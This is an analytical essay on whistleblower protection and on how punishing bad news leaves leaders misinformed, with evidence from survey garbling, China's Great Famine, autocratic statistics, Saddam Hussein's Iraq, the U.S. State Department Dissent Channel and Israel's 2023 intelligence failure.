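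A garbled survey applies the idea to a questionnaire. Suppose a company asks 100 employees whether they have seen a safety problem that management is ignoring. The survey software records every "yes" correctly but changes each "no" to "yes" with probability 0.2. Afterwards, 36% of the recorded answers are "yes". If *s* is the true share, the recorded share is *s* + 0.2 × (1 − *s*), so

*s* = (0.36 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.2.

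About 20 people therefore meant to say "yes", and the software turned about 16 of the other 80 answers into "yes". Of the 36 recorded "yes" answers, only 20 (56%) are genuine. The company learns that a fifth of its staff see a problem, but it cannot prove that any particular person complained. The protection is stronger when complaints are rare. If only 5% of employees meant "yes", about 21% of the recorded "yes" answers would be genuine.

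*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) tested this method on garment workers in Bangladesh. The paper explains that the method encourages candour by making a recorded complaint less incriminating and silence less safe, because a fifth of those who say "no" will have a "yes" on record anyway.

The randomness makes the estimate less accurate. With 100 employees and a true share of 20%, the estimate would typically be off by about 4.5 percentage points. If the software instead picked exactly 20 people in advance and recorded "yes" for them whatever they said, the typical error would fall to about 2 points. But Boudreau and colleagues warn that fixing the number gives employees less protection if the records leak. For example, in a team of five with exactly one automatic "yes", two recorded complaints prove that at least one is real.

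It also matters who adds the randomness. In an older method called randomised response, employees roll a die in private and answer "yes" on certain numbers whatever the truth. A boss can defeat this by telling everyone to say "no" regardless of the die, so that any "yes" stands out. According to *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (2024), this makes the method no better in theory than asking directly, though it did better than expected in the paper's laboratory experiments. Software that randomly changes the answers avoids this problem, but employees then have to trust whoever runs it. A leader who controls the software could have it store the original answers.

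People may also misunderstand the noise that randomised response adds to answers. *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) found that respondents can worry that others will read an innocent answer as an admission. In several of the paper's nine experiments, randomised response produced lower estimates than direct questions.

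### Small teams and indiscriminate leaders

The 56% figure applies only if the leader knows nothing else about the person, but in a small team the leader usually knows more. Suppose only three people understand a certain test, and the leader already thinks there is a 60% chance that a particular one of them would complain about it. A recorded "yes" from that person raises the leader's estimate to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2), or about 88%. A leader who used AI to search logs and e-mails could form many such suspicions, which the survey could then confirm.

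Garbling also works poorly against leaders who don't mind punishing the innocent. Boudreau and colleagues assume that retaliation gets worse as a complaint becomes more likely to be genuine. That assumption fails if a leader punishes all 36 people with a "yes" on record. Someone who says "no" then has a 20% chance of being punished, and someone who says "yes" is certain to be. For an engineer who would lose 10 if punished, speaking up adds 8 to the expected loss instead of 10, so garbling removes only a fifth of the deterrent. A leader could even punish the whole team whenever the estimated share of complaints rises, which would discourage perfectly anonymous reports too.

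Most leaders don't do this because they would lose good people along with the critics. Sacking 36 of 100 employees, including 16 who had not complained, would cripple most companies unless AI could do their work.

An outside auditor who keeps whistleblowers' names secret faces a similar problem, because the company sees the audit and may guess who reported it. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, study auditors who choose their targets partly at random. One intended use is auditing AI developers. They assume that the company knows exactly how the auditor chooses and may know about every report except the one in question. If the auditor guarantees that a single report can change the chance of any sequence of audits by at most 10 percentage points, then watching the audits improves the company's chance of guessing correctly whether someone filed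 that report by at most 5 points.

Auditing at random most of the time and following the reports otherwise would meet this guarantee, but it is hardly better than ignoring the reports. With ten companies, it finds the most-reported one at most 20% of the time, compared with 10% for a purely random choice. Richter and Kusner do better by adding random noise to a running count of reports on each company and auditing the company with the highest noisy count. Their method works well when one company has far more reports than the rest.

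This kind of deniability does little for a lone warning, and no method that keeps the guarantee could do much more. If one report can change the chance of an audit by at most 10 points, a single engineer who sees a catastrophe coming can do little to trigger an audit. Repeating the warning helps, but three reports from the same person weaken the guarantee from 10 points to 30. Such deniability therefore suits widespread problems such as harassment better than a rare technical danger that only two or three people understand.

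### Giving the decision to someone else

A leader can also give up the power to punish, the job of receiving reports, or both. If the leader needs an independent board's consent to dismiss anyone who has filed a safety report, the temptation to punish matters less. Whistleblower laws that let a court reverse a dismissal have a similar effect. If an outside body receives the reports and passes on only the technical content, the leader may never learn whom to punish.

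Giving away power in this way can leave a leader stronger. The Niskanen Center's *The Paradox of Power* recounts the economists North and Weingast's argument that the English Crown gained from committing itself to repay its debts. Lenders became more confident of repayment, so the Crown could borrow far more at much lower interest and was better able to fight its wars with France. The Crown's wider protection of property also contributed to the boom in borrowing by helping the economy grow.

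Such an arrangement fails when the leader can easily take the power back. Suppose overriding the board would lead to a lawsuit, resignations or a public scandal that left the leader worse off by *k*. The gain from punishing then falls from *g* to *g* − *k*. In the case where AI had halved the value of reports, the leader stood to gain 5 and lose 4.5 by punishing, so a *k* of 0.5 would be enough to make the promise believable. Even a weak board can therefore make a promise believable when the leader's reputation is almost enough by itself. But if the leader appoints the board's members, sets their budget and can replace them quietly, *k* is close to zero and the leader still has the power to punish.

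Political scientists have found the same weakness in dictatorships, where rulers often set up parties and councils that appear to limit their power. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that such institutions constrain a ruler only when they give other members of the elite enough access to the state to become challengers. By that standard, a board that controls the company's money or computing power is a better guarantee than an ombudsman with only an office and a telephone line.

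Whoever receives the reports needs watching too. A board member who hopes for the leader's favour may leak a name, and a cautious one may bury a report to avoid trouble. Ercole suggests publishing the outcomes of reports for each named hospital trust, so that outsiders can see which trusts keep dismissing reports. A leader who can no longer fire someone can still leave that person out of meetings and off interesting projects.

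For a ruler with no superior, delegation depends on supporters who can act together. In Myerson's account, a ruler obeys a formal constitution because supporters would take a violation as a sign that the ruler might cheat them next. An independent board or court survives for the same reason. If AI frees a ruler from needing those supporters, the ruler could abolish the board or court as soon as it protects someone the ruler wants to punish.

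## Evidence from autocracies

In 1957, under the "hundred flowers" policy, China's ruler, Mao Zedong, encouraged people to criticise the Communist Party openly. Many did, complaining of repression, the lack of democracy and hasty socialist reforms. Mao had not expected so much resentment, and in June the party began a campaign against "rightists" that took jobs and freedom from nearly half a million people. He had no superior, and no group of supporters stopped him from punishing the critics he had invited. Officials who kept their posts had seen what could happen to critics. Over the next few years many of them greatly exaggerated harvests, and between 16.5 and 45 million people died in a famine.

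### Purges and false harvests

Mao launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to raise farm and industrial output quickly. Local officials competed to announce record crop yields, and the Communist Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, published hundreds of articles celebrating them. National statistics overstated the grain harvest by 88% in 1958 and by 59% in 1959.

The lies were deadly because the state decided how much grain to take based on reported harvests. It claimed 80 to 90% of a farming collective's surplus, the grain beyond the collective's own needs. Suppose a collective grows 100 tonnes and needs 80. If its officials report the truth, the state takes 85% of the 20-tonne surplus and the collective keeps 83 tonnes. If they report 150 tonnes, the state takes 85% of a supposed 70-tonne surplus, or about 60 tonnes, and the collective keeps about 40, half of what it needs.

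Like the advisers in Putkaradze's model, officials who had falsely announced a record harvest could not easily retract the claim. Many accused farmers of hiding grain, ransacked their homes and denied them rations.

*The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) tests whether the purge caused this behaviour. It uses official local histories to count the people purged in each of 1,389 counties, then compares heavily and lightly purged counties before and after the Great Leap began. Many of the victims were government employees, and criticising the state's grain policy was one of the main grounds for being labelled a rightist.

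He and Wu judged that too much grain had been taken from a county if less than 165 kilograms per person remained for the year, which is barely enough to prevent hunger. About half of all counties fell below that line, and a county with 226 purge victims was 11 percentage points more likely to do so than one with 55. The county with more victims also had a death rate about 8% higher, or roughly two extra deaths a year for every 1,000 people.

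Several checks support the view that the purge was a cause. Before 1957, grain supplies and death rates had followed similar trends in both kinds of county. Two earlier campaigns of repression, which had no direct link to grain policy, showed no connection with the famine. He and Wu also compared counties on either side of the front line in China's civil war, which had shifted back and forth with the fighting. The counties that the Communists captured later had about twice as many purge victims and a death rate about 22% higher in 1960. But this comparison cannot rule out that officials in those counties, some of whom had served the previous government, would have felt a need to prove their loyalty even without a purge.

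The evidence on lying is weaker. He and Wu matched 1,888 high-yield claims in *People's Daily* to the counties that made them. By their estimate, the more heavily purged county was only about 2 percentage points more likely to announce a high yield in a given year, and the result is barely statistically significant. It also depends on which claims the newspaper's editors chose to print. He and Wu therefore have stronger evidence that frightened officials took too much grain than that they invented harvests.

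### Quotas set from old harvests

Part of China's Great Famine may have happened even if no one had lied. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) reports that even after the state had taken its share in 1959, the countryside kept enough grain for about 2,300 calories per person a day, nearly three times what the paper estimates people needed to stay alive. Mass starvation was therefore possible only if some areas had far less than others. Across 19 provinces, the paper finds that death rates during the famine were higher where the land produced more food per person. Because reported harvests were unreliable, it estimates the real ones from weather, soil, land area and rural population.

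Meng and colleagues attribute this to information arriving too late. The government set each region's quota in advance, using verified figures from past harvests. Verification often took more than a year, so the figures were usually at least two years old. In their example, two farming regions and a city each need 100 tonnes of food. The government expects one bad year in five and sets quotas that would give everyone equal amounts on average.

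| | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Fixed quota | 106 | 29 | none |
| Food left in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Food left when harvests fall by a fifth | 94 | 107 | 134 |

Only Region A starves, although it grows the most food. If the government had learned of the bad harvest in time, it could have lowered the quota. By a rough calculation, Meng and colleagues attribute 32% to 43% of the famine's deaths to the inflexibility of quotas.

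The rigid quotas may also have been a defence against dishonest reports. Local leaders knew their harvests better than the central government did. Some understated a harvest to keep more grain, and others overstated it to win promotion. If this year's report has no effect on this year's quota, local leaders gain nothing from either lie. But an honest report of a crop failure can't lower the quota either. A leader who stops relying on subordinates because they might lie also loses their honest warnings.

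The two studies disagree about how much the lies mattered. He and Wu describe quotas that rose with officials' false claims, while Meng and colleagues describe quotas based on audited figures. Both accounts can be right if the audits removed only part of the exaggeration, which Meng and colleagues suggest may have happened. They also found that political zeal, measured partly by the size of the purge in each province, explained very little of the variation in death rates between provinces. He and Wu's county data can show differences that provincial averages hide, but the effect they found is modest compared with the scale of the disaster.

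Fear and incapacity also made each other worse. China's government was short of staff, and many villages had no telephone line. The purge then sent many able officials away for re-education in 1958, which left fewer statisticians to estimate the 1959 harvest. A leader who punishes bad news may therefore lose both the people who could have measured the problem and those who would have reported it.

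In July 1959, at a party meeting in Lushan, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned that famine was possible. The autumn procurement that did the most damage was still months away, and Meng and colleagues think that acting on the warning could have saved lives. But many other leaders did not believe that harvests had fallen, or blamed any shortage on weak enforcement of collective farming, and Mao dismissed Peng that September.

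### Ambition as well as fear

Officials who expect no punishment may still distort reports to win promotion. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared Chinese provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with those led by alternate members, who could still hope for the greater power and privileges of full membership. Provinces under alternate members had an excess procurement ratio about 3% higher and about 1.1 more deaths per 1,000 people. Kung and Chen attributed nearly 17% of the excess death rate to rank alone.

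Those figures are no longer safe to use. The American Political Science Review's *Expression of Concern* (2023) warns that the article may contain errors, in its data and its description of the statistical models, that make the core findings unreliable. The original data are unavailable, so nobody can rerun the analysis.

Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, instead compared leaders who ranked just above and just below the line between the two kinds of membership. These leaders should be similar in most respects except that one group already has the higher membership. The difference in grain procurement near the line was three times the average difference between the groups. This is a better design in principle, but China had only about two dozen provinces at the time, so few leaders can have been close to the line. Ambition probably drove some of the excess, but the evidence is too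 weak to show how much.

### Reported growth and night-time lights

The famine is an extreme case, but doubtful figures are common in autocracies. The Soviet government executed the civil servants in charge of the 1937 census because it disliked the results. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates*, looked for exaggeration across 184 countries between 1992 and 2013 by comparing the economic growth that governments reported with satellite measurements of growth in night-time light. Light is a useful check because it increases as economies grow and is hard to fake.

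Autocracies reported more growth than other countries for the same increase in light. If all governments were equally honest, the reported growth should have been about the same. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary, which has the same title, gives the example of true growth of 2% being reported as 2.7%. After 21 years at those rates, the reported economy would be about 15% larger than the real one.

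The gap could also arise if autocracies' economies grow without producing as much light, but Martinez found that it remained after allowing for many differences between countries, including economic structure and level of development. In *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance* (2022), he told the Harris School of Public Policy that the exaggeration is concentrated in public investment and government consumption, which outsiders cannot easily check. Figures for international trade, which other countries can contradict, seem to be sound. Deliberate manipulation would produce that pattern, whereas a difference in lighting would be unlikely to.

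The study measures what governments publish, and a ruler who publishes false figures may privately keep accurate ones. The exaggeration deceives rulers only to the extent that it starts with their subordinates. At least one senior Chinese politician seems to have thought that it did. In 2007 Li Keqiang, who later became premier, was running Liaoning province. He reportedly told the American ambassador that China's figures for economic output were unreliable, and that he looked at electricity use, rail freight and bank lending instead. A leader can use such substitutes for anything that leaves a physical trace, but a design flaw may leave none until it causes an accident.

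### Complaints that superiors never see

Rulers can also try to bypass their officials by letting the public complain about them. Jennifer Pan and Kaiping Chen's *Concealing Corruption* (2018) examines whether this works in China. It compares the complaints citizens posted online with what a monitoring agency passed on to higher-level officials, using rare access to the agency's internal communications with those officials.

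The agency systematically left corruption complaints out of its reports when they implicated lower-level officials or people connected to them through patronage. It seldom deleted or falsified anything. A higher-level official who read the reports would have seen genuine complaints and had no sign that others were missing, even though anyone could read the missing ones online. Leaders rarely have time to read the originals, so whoever prepares the summary decides what they learn.

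Pan and Chen's evidence is unusually direct, because most researchers have to infer what a leader was told. But it comes from one setting, and agencies elsewhere may filter complaints more or less. It also concerns corruption, where the people who control what gets reported have friends to protect. Officials would have less reason to hide a complaint about a broken water main if none of them had been paid to maintain it.

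### What Saddam Hussein heard

After the United States and its allies overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003, American researchers gained access to captured Iraqi records and to dozens of his former officials. Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray drew on both in *Saddam's Delusions* (2006). They recount that in 1982, at a low point in Iraq's war with Iran, Saddam asked his ministers for candid advice. The health minister suggested that he step down until there was peace. Saddam had him killed, and the other ministers then unanimously insisted that Saddam stay. The story came from one of the minister's relatives, who later ran Iraq's military industries.

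Two decades later, Saddam badly misjudged the invasion that removed him. On 30 March 2003, ten days after it began, his secretary instructed the foreign minister to tell France and Russia that Iraq was winning and would accept only an unconditional American withdrawal. American tanks were then about 100 miles south of Baghdad, and the city fell on 9 April. In early April, a Republican Guard commander, Raad Hamdani, learned that Saddam thought the advance from the south was a feint and expected the real attack from the west. By his own account, Hamdani objected, but his superiors told him to follow orders.

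The written instructions are better evidence than the interviews. Many of the officials were prisoners when they spoke, and they had reason to present themselves as honest men whom a tyrant had ignored or silenced. Even the documents do not show whether Saddam believed everything in them, since a ruler near defeat has reasons to sound confident. But he moved troops according to his mistaken view, which suggests he believed it.

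Saddam feared a coup, so he restricted contact between his commanders, who then could not compare what they knew. Tyler Jost examines this choice more widely in *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), using data on many countries and detailed histories of China, India, Pakistan and the United States. He finds that leaders are less likely to miscalculate in international crises when their diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers all take part in decisions and can see one another's information. An agency has less room to distort its claims when it knows its rivals will check them. Leaders do worse when each agency reports to them separately or when they shut the agencies out.

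Many leaders nevertheless avoid institutions that let officials share information, because those officials could also unite against them. Myerson's rulers accept that risk to make their promises believable, but many of Jost's leaders won't accept it to get better information. Jost's statistics cannot fully separate the effects of the institutions from those of the leaders who choose them. A leader who fears the army may also be more likely to blunder into a war for reasons unrelated to the institutions.

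### Autocrats who learn more

Some autocrats do get usable information. In *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009), Egorov, Sonin and the economist Sergei Guriev argue that a freer press helps a dictator find out which officials are incompetent or corrupt, but also helps the public see the dictator's own failures. Dictators who need a productive economy for their revenue have more reason to accept that risk than those who can rely on oil. The economists' data, which followed countries over time, fit this prediction. The press was less free where there was more oil wealth, especially in countries that were not democracies.

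In *Dictatorship and Information* (2023), the political scientist Martin Dimitrov describes a different solution in communist states. Many citizens wrote to the authorities about problems such as housing and shortages. People who wanted a repair or a flat had a reason to describe the problem truthfully and sign their names. The party also received confidential reports from the secret police and from journalists who wrote only for officials, so it could compare sources. Dimitrov also argues that people complain when they still expect the authorities to help, so a fall in complaints is a bad sign. In Bulgaria, complaints declined in the last years of communist rule.

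These successes depended on fairly narrow conditions. The letters concerned services and the conduct of minor officials, and complaining about a leaking roof did not challenge the party's right to rule. The writers needed to see results often enough to keep writing. Whoever received the complaints also had to be outside the control of the people accused, a condition that the Chinese agency Pan and Chen studied did not meet. Finally, the ruler had to want the information, because a dictator with no use for competent officials gains little from learning which ones are incompetent.

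A ruler with AI-amplified power might therefore abandon such channels. If AI systems produced most of a country's wealth and enforced its laws, the ruler would resemble a dictator with oil, who can pay for the state without much cooperation from the population. The comparison suggests the ruler would tolerate less criticism. A letter-writing system could decline less visibly, because officials who no longer needed public goodwill could stop fixing the problems people wrote about, such as bad roofs, and people would stop writing.

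The comparison has limits, because oil can keep flowing under a badly run government, whereas a country run largely by AI might be more vulnerable to technical failures. That would give its ruler a strong reason to seek warnings. But only a small group of engineers could give those warnings, and the ruler could protect them while ignoring everyone else. The ruler might also expect AI surveillance to make the public's complaints unnecessary.

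### Separating fear from ambition and incompetence

An official who inflates a harvest figure may fear a purge, want a promotion or sincerely believe the propaganda. A promise not to punish would address only the fear. He and Wu acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data how much of the change came from fear and how much from the arrival of more zealous officials. They think fear mattered more, because the purge removed less than 8% of party members, often to fill arbitrary quotas, and heavily purged counties did not replace their party secretaries more often. That evidence is reasonable but indirect, since it provides little information about the many officials below the secretary.

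Incompetence can also deprive leaders of good information. The slow harvest figures that Meng and colleagues describe would have caused deaths even if every official had been honest. Leaders who blame dishonesty may partly have a measurement problem, and it is just as easy to make the opposite mistake.

Surviving records may also be misleading. Iraq's files became available because foreign armies overthrew Saddam, and Bulgaria's because communist rule collapsed. If badly informed regimes are more likely to fall, the open archives will make autocrats look more ignorant than they usually are. Regimes still in power release less. He and Wu found purge figures for only about two-thirds of the counties they searched, which they attribute to censorship, although the gaps were unrelated to death rates during the famine. Successful warnings are the hardest to find in any archive. If Mao had listened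 to Peng at Lushan in 1959 and cut the grain quotas, historians might have paid little attention to the meeting.

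## Dissent channels and watchdogs in democratic governments

Elected leaders have less freedom than Mao had to punish people who bring bad news, but sometimes only an official who won't carry out an order stops them. In 1970, more than 50 American diplomats signed a letter to Secretary of State William Rogers opposing the invasion of Cambodia, and the letter leaked. President Richard Nixon called U. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, and demanded that he fire them all. Johnson put him off, and the diplomats kept their jobs (Bird, 1984, *Dissent in the Foreign Service*). An AI personnel system built to follow presidential directives might have fired them immediately.

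### A right to disagree in private

In February 1971, the State Department told its officers that they could submit dissenting statements "without fear of pressure or penalty". Over the next year, this right became the Dissent Channel, which let officers send messages straight to the secretary of state's policy planning staff. The department acted partly because Secretary of State William Rogers had found that he was not getting accurate accounts of the Vietnam War, according to *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 study by the Project On Government Oversight, an American watchdog group. The department also wanted to stop leaks. William Macomber, who led its reforms, called the right of dissent very important and added that "we want to keep it in the house".

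The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998) sets out strong formal protections for dissenters. Supervisors cannot block a message or criticise its author for it in a performance review. The planning staff must acknowledge it within two working days and normally reply within 30 to 60. The department's inspector general investigates reprisals, and anyone who retaliates can be disciplined or even dismissed. But nobody has to act on the message. At some technical agencies, such as the nuclear regulator, a panel instead examines the dispute and an official decides it.

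Few State Department employees use the Dissent Channel. Berndt and Holzer, in *The State Department Dissent Channel*, count 404 messages in the department's retired files, an average of almost nine a year between 1972 and 2017. The department had about 25,000 Foreign Service and Civil Service employees in 2017, so that average is roughly one message a year for every 2,800 employees.

Such a low number could mean that people are afraid, that they think the channel is useless, or that they can disagree openly without it. Officials were already arguing about this in 1984, when Bird counted only three messages by November. The director general of the Foreign Service suggested that the decline might be a success, because people were putting their views into ordinary policy papers. John Reinertson, who had just stepped down as chairman of the staff forum that monitored the channel, blamed fear.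 High numbers are ambiguous too. The record was 33 messages, in 1977, but as many as a dozen came from one man whose embassy would not forward his reports.

### What happened to the senders

Arthur Purcell, a labour officer in Australia, reported that the Australian government was handling industrial relations poorly and that Communists did not control the trade unions. His ambassador disagreed, and Purcell received the lowest performance rating of his career. A new ambassador then asked Washington to transfer him, and Purcell took early retirement at the end of 1977.

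Almost a year later, a grievance board found that Purcell's superiors had penalised him for using the channel, and it removed the poor ratings from his file. He had also asked for letters of reprimand for the officers responsible. The board refused, noting that the two ambassadors were political appointees and had no performance folders for such letters.

Other dissenters' careers suffered sooner. In April 1971, two months after the State Department announced the right to dissent, Archer Blood, the consul general in Dhaka, sent a telegram urging the United States to act against mass killings by Pakistan's army. The Nixon administration pressed Secretary of State William Rogers to recall him to Washington. In 1974, Thomas Boyatt, who ran the department's Cyprus office, sent a dissent criticising the policy of Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. Boyatt lost his post within days. Five months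 later he received a reply that only acknowledged his message.

Boyatt became an ambassador after Kissinger left. Changes of government make a leader's promise less reliable, but they can also cut a punishment short, so an official who expects to outlast the leader has less to fear. This is little help to officials who are near retirement or whose careers end before the leader leaves. The Foreign Service dismisses officers who are not promoted in time, so a few lukewarm reviews can end a career, and it is rarely possible to prove from them that the officer was retaliated against.

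The most recent proven case of retaliation that the Project On Government Oversight describes dates from the 1990s. Jean Kennedy Smith, the ambassador to Ireland, retaliated against two subordinates who had used the channel to oppose a visa for the president of Sinn Féin, the political arm of the Provisional IRA. The inspector general confirmed the retaliation and the secretary of state reprimanded her, but she kept her job. Complaints of retaliation in 2014 and 2015 were not substantiated. A handful of cases in half a century may mean that reprisals are rare, or that few people can prove them. Joseph Cassidy, a former diplomat who had used the channel himself, advised a colleague to avoid it unless this was "the issue of her career".

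### Heard and overruled

Dissent messages seldom seem to change policy, even when their senders come to no harm. Bird credits only one of the early dissents he describes with changing policy outright, a request for signs warning American travellers about danger on the Pan-American Highway in Panama. Another won a limited exception to a rule against new United Nations spending. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017) concludes that the publicly known messages may rarely affect foreign policy, except for a 1992 message on Bosnia that some credit as an impetus for the 1995 peace agreement.

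Berndt and Holzer, who both worked for the department, argue that the channel has more influence than this suggests, because messages prompt policy reviews, shift timetables and shape how leaders think about a problem years later. Holzer helped oversee the channel, which gave her inside knowledge of it but also a reason to defend it. The public record probably does understate the channel's successes. Most messages stay classified unless somebody leaks them, and a diplomat whose advice the secretary has quietly taken has little reason to leak it.

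In 2016, 51 diplomats signed a message urging military strikes against Syrian President Bashar al-Assad's forces. After it leaked, Secretary of State John Kerry met ten of them for about half an hour and reportedly called the memo "very good", according to DW's *Kerry meets diplomats who dissented with Obama on Syria* (2016). The dissent channel had carried the message past every level below the president, but the decision was Barack Obama's, and his policy did not change. He may have had good reasons to reject the advice, since the diplomats were recommending a war policy and could have been wrong.

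The following year, about 1,000 employees signed a dissent against President Donald Trump's ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries. The White House press secretary, Sean Spicer, said that they "should either get with the program or they can go". The main author, Bethany Milton, told the Project On Government Oversight that she never felt retaliation, though she knew one person who she believed had suffered it and who quietly retired. The number of signatories may have protected most of them, but the dissent did not change the policy either.

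A message can also arrive too late for the procedure to work. NBC Bay Area's *Diplomats Urged State Dept. to Begin Evacuations From Afghanistan Last Month* (2021) cites a source who told NBC News that about two dozen diplomats in Kabul sent a warning on 13 July 2021. They said the Taliban might take over Afghanistan and urged the State Department to begin an airlift. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August, but under the department's normal timetable a full reply was not due until 24 August at the earliest. Forty years earlier, an officer in Poland had used the dissent channel to warn that martial law was imminent. The Polish government imposed it shortly afterwards, so he never got an answer.

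The effect of the Kabul message is still in dispute. Secretary of State Antony Blinken told Congress that the collapse was faster than in even the government's most pessimistic assessments, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Tony Blinken Tells Congress 'No One Anticipated' Taliban Takeover of Afghanistan*. He also testified that he took into account what he read in the channel. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused him of ignoring the warning. Blinken eventually let McCaul and the committee's senior Democrat read the message, but they could not discuss its classified contents, so the public cannot compare the warning with what Blinken did next.

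The secrecy that protects a dissenter can also protect a leader who ignored the dissent. In 1975, a House committee demanded Boyatt's memorandum on Cyprus. Kissinger argued that handing it over would harm diplomats who had written in confidence, and he persuaded the committee to accept a mixture of several documents instead. Boyatt later complained that the State Department had cut his text into pieces and scattered them among "other drivel" to disguise it.

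### Inspectors general and the thirty-day notice

Inspectors general are watchdogs inside American government agencies who investigate waste, fraud and lawbreaking. They do not settle policy disputes, but people who raise such disputes may depend on them. Users of the Dissent Channel, for example, depend on inspectors general when they suffer reprisals. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and an explanation before removing an inspector general.

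On 24 January 2025, days after returning to office, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including the one at the State Department, without doing either. AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* reports that each received the same two-sentence e-mail citing "changing priorities". Government Executive (2025) reports that the White House called them "rogue, partisan bureaucrats" who had turned the justice system into a weapon.

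Eight of them sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law, saying "That much is obvious", CBS News reports. But she did not give them their jobs back, because Trump could lawfully dismiss them again after giving Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons, and she did not consider 30 lost days of work irreparable harm. She put their claim for back pay on hold until the Supreme Court decided a related case about Trump's attempt to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission. By then, Trump had nominated successors at four of the agencies, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

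The law gave no one a veto over such dismissals. It required only a delay and an explanation, and Trump lost little in court by skipping both. A protection like this, much like a board that a leader can easily override, can look solid for years if no leader has a strong reason to test it.

The White House attributed the dismissals to "changing priorities" and did not tie them to any particular report, so they are not clear evidence that it was punishing bad news. But they may still discourage the remaining inspectors general from reporting it, because "changing priorities" could refer to almost anything they publish, and no report was named to show them what to avoid.

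### Israel's official contrarians

Israel took a different approach after Egypt and Syria's surprise attack in October 1973. An official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, blamed rigid assumptions in military intelligence. Military intelligence then set up a small unit, known as Ipcha Mistabra (Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely"), to argue against the service's prevailing view. Because disagreeing is their job, the unit's members should not need unusual courage to speak. Israel also gave its two civilian intelligence services, the Mossad and the Shin Bet, analysts who could report directly to political leaders.

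In the three weeks before Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, the head of the Israeli military's Devil's Advocate Unit warned four times that Hamas might soon start a confrontation. Two were written warnings sent to all senior military and political decision-makers, according to a Channel 12 report relayed in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. Senior officials ignored both, as The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* recounts. The attackers killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

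By then the unit had little standing. Bar (2024), in *7 October*, writes that the army had cut the unit's staff and lowered its commander's rank until the unit "had lost its relevance". The army could weaken the unit this way without punishing the contrarians or forbidding them to write, and the cuts probably attracted little attention while the border was quiet.

An official contrarian's warnings also give readers less reason for alarm because readers expect it to disagree, and higher rank would not change that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack in a given month is 2%. If the unit warns before every attack but also in half of all quiet months, its warning raises the chance only to about 4%. A warning from an ordinary analyst who misses half of all attacks, but raises a false alarm in only one quiet month in 50, would raise it to about 34%. To judge how reasonable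 the generals were, one would need to know how often the unit had predicted attacks that never came.

But that cannot be the whole explanation, because people with no duty to disagree fared no better. The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research centre, found that superiors ignored many junior analysts and border sentries who raised the alarm. One intelligence report warned that Hamas planned to take 200 to 250 hostages, and junior officials say they flagged it to senior officers, according to Lawfare. Protecting these people from retaliation would have changed little, because they had already spoken up.

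### Dismissals after unwelcome findings

In 2025, the Trump administration removed several American officials soon after their agencies produced findings that contradicted the president or embarrassed him. NBC News' *U.S. diplomats say they're reluctant to share inconvenient truths* describes three cases:

- In May, the administration fired two of the country's most senior intelligence analysts. They had overseen an assessment that contradicted its claim that Venezuela's government directed the Tren de Aragua gang.
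- On 1 August, Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after her office reported a weakening job market. He said, without evidence, that the numbers were "faked".
- In late August, the general in charge of the Defense Intelligence Agency lost his post. An early assessment by his agency had found that American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites had a limited effect, whereas Trump had said that the sites were "obliterated".

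White House spokesperson Anna Kelly defended the administration's general approach, saying unelected officials should follow the agenda people had voted for. The State Department said Secretary of State Marco Rubio valued candid insights but would not tolerate people who used their positions to undermine the president. Critics saw a demand for loyalty that would leave Trump badly informed. The timing supports their reading, especially for the jobs report, because Trump's stated complaint was about the numbers. The timing is weaker evidence in the other two cases, since a president can lose confidence in an official for several reasons at once.

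Other officials can become more careful without knowing the true reason. In August the American Foreign Service Association, the diplomats' union, warned its members that leaders were recalling diplomats from embassies after "less-than-positive analysis", and that even a discreet remark could be used against them. Its vice-president, Rohit Nepal, said many colleagues were "afraid to hit send". Similarly, in 2003 the NASA engineer Rodney Rocha drafted an email about possible damage to the shuttle Columbia but did not send it.

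The State Department also listed "fidelity" first among its criteria for promotion. Diplomats seeking senior posts must now show that they resolve uncertainty "on the side of fidelity to one's chain of command". The department said the new criteria would reward competence and results instead of diversity. But under this wording, diplomats who suspect a problem and can't prove it are expected to side with their superiors.

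It is harder to tell how much reporting has changed. In the American Foreign Service Association's survey, *At the Breaking Point* (2025), 98% of about 2,100 respondents reported lower morale and 77% were concerned about the fidelity rating. Among those reconsidering their careers, 41% mentioned fear of being personally targeted. The respondents were union members who chose to answer. By then the government had laid off colleagues and removed bargaining rights, so low morale had many causes. The survey did not count reports that people had softened or never sent. The government's annual employee survey might have allowed a comparison with earlier years, but the administration cancelled the 2025 edition, saying it wanted to revise the questions.

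The effect probably differs between agencies. Statisticians produce a jobs figure by a fixed procedure that many people know, so frightened staff cannot alter it as easily as a diplomat can soften a judgement about a foreign government. Similarly, the autocracies in Martinez's study seemed to exaggerate most where outsiders could not check their claims.

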